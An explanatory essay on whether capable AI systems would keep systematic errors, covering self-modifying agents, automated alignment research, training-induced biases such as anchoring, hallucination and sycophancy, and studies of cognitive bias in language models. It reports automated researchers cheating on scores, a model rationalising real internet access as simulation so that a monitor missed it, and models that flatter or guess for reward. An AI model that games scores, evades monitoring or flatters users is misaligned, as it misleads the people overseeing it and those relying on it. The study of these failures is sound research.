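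Decision theory offers a possible example of an error that an AI would only partly repair. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a sealed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses whichever act will cause the best result. It takes both boxes, because taking the second cannot change what is in the first. If the agent learns about the game before the predictor examines it, it has a good reason to rewrite itself to leave the second box. If the predictor has already decided what to put in the sealed box, the agent has no such reason, and any successor it builds for this game will also take both. Causal decision theorists deny that taking both boxes is a mistake, but if it is one, self-modification corrects it only for predictions that have not yet been made.

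Krueger admits that rationality is not really a single scale, and he gives two reasons why a limit might not hold in practice. First, random changes combined with competition between systems could carry AI past a point that deliberate self-improvement would never cross. Second, an agent can get around a restriction without modifying itself. Krueger and a commenter both remembered hearing of simulated agents that had no lasting memory and learned to store information in their surroundings, in one case in the position of an agent's own arms. Neither could find the source at the time.

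In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah thought the thesis was true only of systems built to pursue goals. Krueger replied that even a goal-directed system might consider only a restricted range of hypotheses, and could still be superhuman. Such a system would make systematic errors whenever the truth lay outside that range.

### An agent certain that 51 is prime

A commenter called dxu proposed testing the thesis on an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have given it a probability of 1 for the statement "51 is prime". The agent can never learn that the statement is false (51 is 3 × 17), because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. In the test case, this agent then builds a successor.

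According to dxu, the successor will not have the agent's fixed belief that 51 is prime. The agent thinks any intelligent system could work out that 51 is prime, so it has no reason to write this into the design. The successor does the arithmetic and gets the right answer, so the error disappears even though the agent never noticed it.

This works if the agent designs a new reasoner from scratch. If it copies itself and changes only the parts that seem to need improvement, it will also copy the belief that 51 is prime, since it sees nothing wrong with it. It could also pass the error on by writing training examples for its successor that list 51 among the primes. And if it tested the successor before handing over, it would see the answer "51 = 3 × 17" as a fault and might keep changing the successor until it stopped giving that answer, so testing could preserve an error that would otherwise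 have been lost.

dxu also points out that the example concerns an almost perfect agent with one small flaw added, and that agents which don't fit the model of rationality so neatly, such as humans, may behave differently. Early human-level AI could easily be like this, with errors spread through the way it handles evidence, including evidence about how good its successor is.

An agent is less likely to lose its preferences through neglect than its beliefs, because it uses its preferences to decide what a good successor would be. Another commenter on Krueger's post argued that self-modification would remove some kinds of irrationality and leave others. For example, an agent that cares only about the next hour would build a successor that cares only about that same hour. Long after the hour had passed, the successor might still be using the universe's resources to pursue time travel, in case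 it could improve what happened in that hour.

Bales's agent with circular preferences faces a similar problem. A consistent successor would have to reverse one of the three preferences, and whichever one it reverses, it will sometimes pay for an exchange that the original considers a loss. Bales assumes that the original cares which outcome occurs, no matter which agent causes it. If the original cared only about its own possessions, it might not mind what its successor bought.

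A successor with the same circular preferences could also lose money, by paying repeatedly to go round the circle. An agent that kept track of the money might prefer a successor that makes one bad exchange to one that makes hundreds. The example still shows that an agent may have no version of itself to aim for that it would regard as simply better, but it doesn't show that circular preferences would last for ever.

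### How small errors could grow

Self-modification could make errors worse as well as leave them in place. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that being able to change itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, provided that the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) analysed mathematically what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

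Tětek and colleagues model an agent that earns between 0 and 1 units of value at each step, forever, and can replace its whole way of choosing actions at any time. The agent counts value one step away as worth γ times as much as value now, where γ is less than 1, so the most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. They define four imperfect agents and work out how much each could lose, in the worst case, from step *t* onwards.

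| Agent | Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step *t* |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Its choice can be worse than the best one by up to ε in total discounted value | ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, but never more than 1/(1−γ) |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1−γ) |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) |
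| Impatient | It discounts the future more steeply than it should | A fixed amount that depends on the two discount factors |

Only the limit on the ε-optimiser's loss contains *t*, so only its loss can grow over time. The other three agents choose perfectly given their beliefs and goals, but some of those beliefs or goals are wrong.

As an example of this growth, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1. Suppose an agent earns the full amount for 44 steps and then becomes an agent that never earns anything again. The loss is the full 10 units when measured from step 45, but discounting reduces it to 0.9<sup>44</sup> × 10, or about 0.097, when measured from the first step. This is less than 0.1, so the plan is good enough for an ε-optimiser.

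By step 2 the loss is closer and counts for about 0.108, more than the permitted error of 0.1. An ε-optimiser that could not change itself would still have to meet that limit at step 2, so it would have to drop the plan. But a successor is in charge by then, and only the first agent had to meet the limit. In general, a loss of δ at step *t* counts for γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the start. The first agent can ignore it if this is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>.

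The three agents with faulty knowledge or goals avoid this because they never accept a change that is worse by their own judgement, and the error in that judgement is limited. Their errors do not grow, but the result gives no reason to think self-modification would reduce them. The limits can also be high. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the ε-ignorant agent's probabilities gives a limit of about 9.5 units out of 10, and Tětek and colleagues show that the true worst case is at least half the limit.

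The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, it would give a distant disaster full weight from the start. Tětek and colleagues argue that designers may introduce discounting simply because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and that these designers would still care about the losses the agent ignores. The model also gives the agent unlimited power to change itself, gives people no way to correct it, and attaches no reward or penalty to self-modification. Above all, the result describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly, and the agent that works for 44 steps and then stops is a deliberately extreme example. They leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to change itself.

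In the model, the loss can never exceed ε if every new version has to meet the original standard, judged from the time it takes over. But this precaution requires someone to be able to measure how far a version falls short.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

Bales doubts that AI will modify itself in the way Omohundro described, and thinks it is more likely to help train later systems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most advanced models already contribute to developing their successors. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that retrains language models to reduce specified faults, such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

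In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. Some are close to systematic errors of reasoning, such as sycophancy, unsupported claims about a source, and confident answers to questions the model cannot answer. Others, such as deception and power seeking, have more to do with a model's goals.

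For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor and shared the results. The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 40% to 85%, for example, closed three quarters of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the score on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and Claude could not train the model to imitate a stronger one.

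Claude found methods that reduced all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark Claude had not seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude's best methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the humans tried to address. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

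Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is the closest the study came to an AI repairing its own successor. The result is weaker than it looks because the score came from Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, and Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose its methods.

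Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that the methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure. The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods in the reported results came from cheating, but a monitor can miss better-hidden cheating.

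### Errors that nobody has named

Each of the ten faults already had a name and a set of benchmarks when Claude started work. People had decided what counted as an error and checked that the benchmarks measured it. This preparation mattered, because when the researchers gave Claude only one benchmark to improve, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

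The belief that 51 is prime would be easy to correct in this way. The agent cannot recognise the error, but its developers can, and a few test questions about prime numbers would expose it. Errors are most likely to last when neither the developers nor the AI recognise them.

In 2026, Anthropic described an error that came close to this. During a security exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 kept interpreting evidence that it was connected to the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic had seen milder forms of such biased reasoning before, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was. When other copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they were much more likely to interpret it correctly. So the model could recognise the error but did not do so during the task. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would also have missed the incident, because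 the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

This may not have been an honest mistake. The model behaved much the same when researchers strengthened the evidence of a real connection, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so it may have been looking for reasons to carry on. Anthropic did not find a single cause, but identifying the behaviour and adding tests for it let developers start to reduce it, and two later models show less of it.

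*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing safety research will make errors that are particularly hard to find, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. It focuses mainly on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. If people train an AI by rewarding research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some may also be errors that no human would think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming.

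More checking by AI may not help much if the checkers share the same faults. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of an AI to be closer to the second case, because they share the same weights, training data and training process. Human reviewers share biases too, and the paper does not measure how much worse the problem would be with AI. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. In AI safety research, the first clear sign of a mistake could be harm from a system that people had wrongly judged safe.

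Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using records of how earlier generations failed. Developers could then write tests for those failures before they appeared. But the records contain only failures that somebody noticed, so the predictions would probably be most accurate for new versions of familiar errors.

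## Why might training leave systematic errors in a capable system?

A modern AI system learns its beliefs in training instead of having them written in by hand. Developers choose a network and a score, and a training process repeatedly adjusts the network to improve the score. This pushes the system towards better answers, so an error like believing that 51 is prime survives either because the system lacks the time, capacity or data to do better, or because the score measures something slightly different from being right.

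### Stopping before the answer

Even a very fast computer can't, in general, reason exactly about a problem with many parts. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and 300 facts in about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Doubling the computer's speed would let it check every combination for just one more fact. Lieder and colleagues (2017) likewise say in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that a person could spend a lifetime reasoning exactly about one complicated everyday situation.

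When a system can't compute an answer, bias comes from whatever shortcut it uses to give one anyway, not from the limits of computation alone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a superhuman AI cannot escape these limits, but if it is asked to decrypt a message and can't, "I don't know" is a valid answer.

Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates, shows how a good shortcut can cause systematic errors. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, the number came from a wheel of fortune.

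Lieder and colleagues worked out how a reasoner would make the best use of limited time. Their reasoner starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to its estimate. It accepts every change that makes the estimate more plausible, and some that make it less plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes the same amount of time and removes roughly a fixed fraction of the remaining bias, so later steps reduce the bias by less and less.

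Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchor is 200. Each step halves the error but adds a penalty of 5, and each unit of error left at the end adds a penalty of 1. The total penalty after *t* steps is 100/2<sup>t</sup> + 5t.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 20 | 26.25 |
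| 5 | 3.125 | 25 | 28.125 |

The agent should stop after four steps, because a fifth would add a penalty of 5 and remove only 3.125 units of error. It answers 106.25. If the anchor had been 0, it would have answered 93.75. The error is always toward the anchor, so anyone who knows the anchor can predict the error's direction.

Reducing the penalty for computation makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. If the penalty per step is 1 instead of 5, the agent takes six steps and stops 1.56 units short. Raising the penalty for error has a similar effect. If the penalty is 10 per unit of error and still 5 per step, the agent takes seven steps and stops 0.78 units short.

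The agent in this example could avoid the bias by doing the same calculation. After one step it has moved from 200 to 150, and if it knows that each step halves the gap, it can infer that the answer is 100. In the fuller model the steps are random and the agent doesn't know how far it still has to go, so it can't extrapolate. It might still learn from experience that its estimates tend to fall short, and push them further. Arbital argues along these lines that a capable agent will correct any error people can predict, but the argument holds here only if the agent finds out the right answers afterwards.

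The random steps also make individual answers vary. Averaging many answers that start from the same anchor removes the variation but leaves the bias. Averaging answers from both high and low anchors would work better.

The model fits human behaviour fairly well. In one experiment, half the participants got a low anchor and half a high one, and the two groups' estimates differed by about 48% of the distance between the anchors. The model predicted 53%. Lieder and colleagues chose two of the model's settings to fit these data, so the close match is weak evidence, but the model also predicted moderately well which questions would produce the largest biases. In two further experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people adjust less when taking time is penalised and more when errors are penalised.

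None of this is evidence about machines, but Lieder and colleagues point out that many methods that improve an answer step by step have the same diminishing returns. One is gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks.

### Three ways a trained system falls short

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that training produces a system that actually achieves its objective. They measure how far a trained system falls short by its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and divide the shortfall into three parts:

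trained system's loss − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

**Approximation error** arises when a system is too simple to represent the right answer. Kalai and colleagues give an example from the language models of the 1980s and 1990s, many of which predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model has to complete them the same way. If both come up equally often and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time. A better design can fix this error, but more data cannot. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that, in one idealised language, a program with a short context can reproduce the language exactly if it is given a small memory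 for reasoning.

**Estimation error** arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. Maier and colleagues mention image-recognition systems that learned to associate insects with foliage because it was the usual background in their training photographs. These systems may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Adding a few thousand photographs of insects on pavements might correct this, even though a million more of insects on leaves would not.

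**Optimisation error** arises when training stops before it finds the best settings. A program might start by valuing every house at zero and raise its valuations a little with each round of training. If its developers stop training too soon, it will undervalue nearly every house, for much the same reason that the agent above stopped on the side of its anchor. More computation would reduce this error, but developers often stop early on purpose.

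Maier and colleagues claim that these errors "guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective". Their equation supports a weaker claim, because it gives the size of the shortfall but not its direction. For example, the old language model would be wrong equally often whether it always wrote "his mind", which would be a systematic error about women, or chose between "his" and "her" at random. The shortfall could also be too small to matter.

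A smaller problem with the equation is that the optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. A system that fits its training data as closely as possible may do worse in the real world than one whose training stopped earlier, which is one reason developers stop early. The total shortfall still cannot be negative, so their conclusion that a trained system will almost surely be imperfect is reasonable for any realistic task.

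Maier and colleagues have a better argument for systematic errors in particular. Many different rules fit any finite set of training data, and most of them give wrong answers on other data. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules, so if a green background identifies insects nearly as well as six legs do, a network may learn the background. The resulting errors follow a pattern, which a person could discover and perhaps exploit. Maier and colleagues expect some of these errors to persist however large models and datasets become. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how common or serious the remaining errors will be.

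### The pull of familiar text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training would affect the model's behaviour even when people used it for other tasks. They predicted that the model would be more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

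When OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it got 51% of messages right if the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% if it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. When it counted 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text than 29.

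GPT-4 was also worse at rare versions of a task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common on the internet than ones that shift it by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as a fluent remark about being unprepared for the apocalypse.

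In all these cases, the error is towards what is more common. Leaning that way is often sensible under uncertainty. Someone reading smudged handwriting does well to guess the more common word, but should stop once the letters are clear. Training on more internet text would not remove this tendency, because that text would contain the same common words and tasks.

Training on reasoning reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to work through problems step by step. The model was almost as good at rare versions of the tasks as at common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, and from the usual first letters with 100%.

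o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more likely, scoring 92% on the cipher task for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Its weakness on rare tasks also returned when the researchers made sorting into reverse alphabetical order harder by using only words that began with the letter i. Even when o1 was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes did much more hidden reasoning on the rare one. Apparently some of the original difficulty remained, and o1 was using extra computation to overcome it. A tight limit on reasoning might therefore bring some of the errors back.

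Instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that working out an explicit strategy for the cipher task, such as how to continue from z to a, helped most with uncommon shifts. Not every model benefited, and GPT-4o got worse because it often confused the positions of s and t. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run ordinary code, which would shift the letters regardless of how likely the result is.

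o1 is now two years old, but newer models still show a similar pull. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, gave models tables of football data and told them to use only those tables. In one version the facts were real. In the other, the researchers had changed some of them, such as the capitals of countries and the clubs' stadiums. They asked 214 questions about each version. When a question only required reading one table, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions. When it had to connect several tables, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with the altered facts, and when it also had to compare or order records, 19 points lower. Wang and Liu read the explanations for the answers that had changed and found that the models had often used familiar facts instead of the ones in the tables.

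Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only about five points on the hardest questions, or four out of 74. Both models are small and inexpensive, and Wang and Liu did not ask them to reason step by step, so stronger models may do better. But the pull is not limited to small models. *Rashid* (2026) reports that when researchers gave GPT-5.1 enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it consistently identified the hidden language as English, even though its task was to decipher the text and then translate it into English.

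### Scoring that rewards guesses

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace the habit to both stages of training.

During the first stage, a model learns many facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose someone uses the model as a judge, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this judge on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. If it is wrong about a fraction *m* of them, then roughly

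share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2*m*

So a model that misjudges a quarter of the statements about birthdays will get at least about half wrong when it writes its own. The exact result subtracts two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays. The other is small when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data, which ordinary next-word training encourages.

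For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many more are missing from the data altogether. More data would add some of the missing facts, but hardly anyone has written down the birthdays of some obscure people, and a model can't work out a date it has never seen by thinking for longer.

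A system that doesn't know an answer can still decline to give one, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. This appears to conflict with a proof by Xu and others, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes as showing that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The conflict is mostly about definitions, because Xu and others count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, which presumably includes a refusal to answer.

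The second stage of training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a birthday chosen at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

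Human feedback may also contribute to systematic errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training rewards a plausible made-up answer more than an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. The dates look like random errors, and anyone who asked several times would notice that they disagreed. The systematic error is that the model kept answering when it should have declined. People can predict that it will answer without knowing which date it will give.

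Guessing may not be an error of reasoning. A student is right to guess in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, and a model that learned to guess from such exams has correctly learned what they reward. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models have usable information about their own uncertainty. If so, the failure is closer to pursuing the wrong goal, and a better scoring method might correct it without giving the model more knowledge. But some misjudgement may also be involved, since GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

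Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it must be to answer. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

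### Feedback that rewards agreement

To train a language model on human feedback, a company usually asks people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose two answers are equally good but only one agrees with the user. Ideal raters would choose each half the time, while real raters might choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. Collecting a million more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of that 60%, and the reward model would still learn to score agreeable answers higher. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and others in which raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. It also cites Shapira and others, who showed mathematically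 that if agreeable answers already tend to earn high rewards, training will make the model more agreeable.

The direction of the resulting error depends on the user, much as the direction of anchoring depends on the anchor. Someone who thinks their business plan is sound will tend to be told that it is, while their sceptical partner will tend to be told about its problems. These errors might cancel out across many users, but that doesn't help either person. Leaving one's own opinion out of the question may help more than asking the same question again.

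*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. This is true of more comparisons of the same kind, but other methods may work. For example, a company could give its raters the correct answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a form of training that prevents the model from becoming more agreeable and otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced. This wouldn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Claude's automated researchers also reduced sycophancy in small models once they had benchmarks for it.

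Sycophancy, like guessing, does not require the model to be mistaken. The model may represent a plan's weaknesses accurately and still praise the plan, like the program that calculates 100 and reports 110.

### When an error costs points

People who expect these errors to disappear can point to letter counting. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", when there is one. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out and reliably counts the Ds correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the training in reasoning made the difference.

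This fits the results for o1 on rare tasks and suggests that making models bigger is not the main remedy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 19 open models and found that how developers trained a model predicted its performance and strategy better than its size did. A computer can check answers to letter-counting and cipher problems, so developers can easily reward success on them. Kalai and colleagues report that the second stage of training has also reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, even though the training text repeats them.

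Reinforcement learning does much less to correct errors that don't affect the reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that the usual methods for teaching a model to follow instructions left demographic biases in place. The researchers then changed the training so that prompts differing only in irrelevant details about a person had the same expected reward. This made the model treat such prompts more alike without making its answers worse.

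When the score rewards an error, better training can make the error worse. Maier and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A more capable system will guess more convincingly if guesses earn points, and flatter more skilfully if raters like flattery. Competition between developers would not correct this if they compete on the same scores.

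An error can also survive because ordinary tests reward the habit that causes it. Many questions about tables concern real people and places, so a model that ignores the table and answers from memory will usually be right. Wang and Liu found the problem only because they changed the facts in the tables. A company using private or recently updated data might not discover it until the model gave a familiar answer that was no longer true.

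## Do current models repeat human biases or make errors of their own?

Language models may learn people's biases from their training text, or make errors that no person would. To find out, researchers give them the experiments that psychologists have used on people since the 1970s. Existing psychology research will help to predict any errors that models share with people, but researchers will have to discover any others from scratch.

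### The early studies

In 2023, the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a set of classic problems. One describes a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people pick the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that GPT-3 also made this error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

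Thilo Hagendorff and two colleagues soon found that such errors were disappearing. They tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* that the larger models made fewer errors, with GPT-4 answering over 90% of the questions correctly. In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found plenty of irrationality, but much of it did not look human. Models made mistakes in arithmetic, reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer, or reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Avena and colleagues think the studies disagree partly because they tested different models, all of them now obsolete, on different tasks.

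### Six biases, with more time to think

Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct, so models that reason before they answer might be less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 short stories about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each story had two versions that were meant to differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan asked each question ten times and varied how much the reasoning models could think, making 12,350 calls in all.

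The score for each bias is how far the average answer moved between the two versions, as a share of the whole scale. It is positive if the answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Give estimates close to an arbitrary number | +0.163 |
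| Framing | Take more risks when the same outcomes sound like losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Care more about a loss than an equal gain | −0.586 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Availability | Think events are likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 |

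Anchoring was the only bias that matched the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. Framing reliably had the opposite effect to the one it has in humans. Loss aversion, escalation and confirmation bias also had negative scores, meaning opposite to the human direction, in every model, but with five vignettes per bias, Kraishan could not rule out that five others would have given a different result. The availability score was too small and inconsistent to count as a bias in either direction.

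Longer reasoning did not reliably change any of the six. The reasoning models were also no less biased than similar models that answered immediately. Their answers shifted slightly more in all four families, but the difference could be due to chance. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, more reasoning moved the average score slightly further from the human direction.

Most of the models did not think much longer when Kraishan raised the token limit. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens (the chunks in which models read and write text) at every setting above zero. Claude averaged 620 when allowed 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and averaged between about 1,100 and 1,600. So a page or two of thought does not seem to remove these biases, but the experiment did not test what an hour would do. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on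 all five anchoring vignettes. The reduction was less than a tenth of the effect and just short of statistical significance.

The loss aversion result may not be an error. Kraishan counts any shift between the two versions as a bias, reasoning that both contain the same relevant information, but also observes that an agent that simply maximised expected value would produce the same negative score on these vignettes. If so, the two versions must differ in something relevant, and the largest number in the table may reflect good choices by the models. The reversed framing effect is harder to defend as rational, because a rational agent's choice should not shift in either direction when only the description changes.

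Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality. Jhang found a similar reversal in newer models for hindsight bias, people's tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Jhang described 90 everyday situations to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, revealed an outcome, and asked them to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. On average, the models gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't been given it. They may have corrected for a bias they didn't have, and they may also have recognised the experiment, since hindsight bias is a common subject in the text that models learn from.

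### Errors that depend on the form of the question

Some errors depend only on where an option appears in a list. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on opinion questions. The models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%. When the models compared two items, reversing the order changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases and Qwen's in 66%. People also favour early options in some surveys, but *CogBias* did not test people on the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are worse than us. All three models are older ones that don't reason at length before answering.

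Instructions meant to reduce bias worked well against the preference for the first option, but made judgement biases such as anchoring slightly worse. Huang and colleagues also searched Llama and Qwen for a pattern of internal activity that accompanied each bias, and subtracted it while the model was answering. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting a random pattern worked nearly as well, so they probably hadn't isolated the biases themselves. The strongest corrections also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of its other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

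Changing the form of the answer can also reduce one model's errors while increasing another's. People sometimes make better estimates if they guess several times and take the average. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and compared the weighted average with a single estimate. In one test, models were told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. The weighted average was about 11 percentage points further from 100% than the single estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but about 4 points closer for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

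### Famous puzzles in disguise

Avena and colleagues remark that the old errors no longer appeared when they repeated classic tests of bias on the latest commercial models. They give no figures, and the claim seems to contradict Kraishan, who found anchoring in every model tested.

Both results can be right, because the tests measure different things. A classic test is a famous problem, often with one correct answer, and a model's training data may include many copies of it with the solution. Kraishan's vignettes are not famous, and the score measures how far an irrelevant detail moves the answer, whatever the answer is. A model could solve the Linda problem, and an arbitrary number could still affect its estimate of next year's sales. The two results partly agree, since five of Kraishan's six biases did not appear in their human form.

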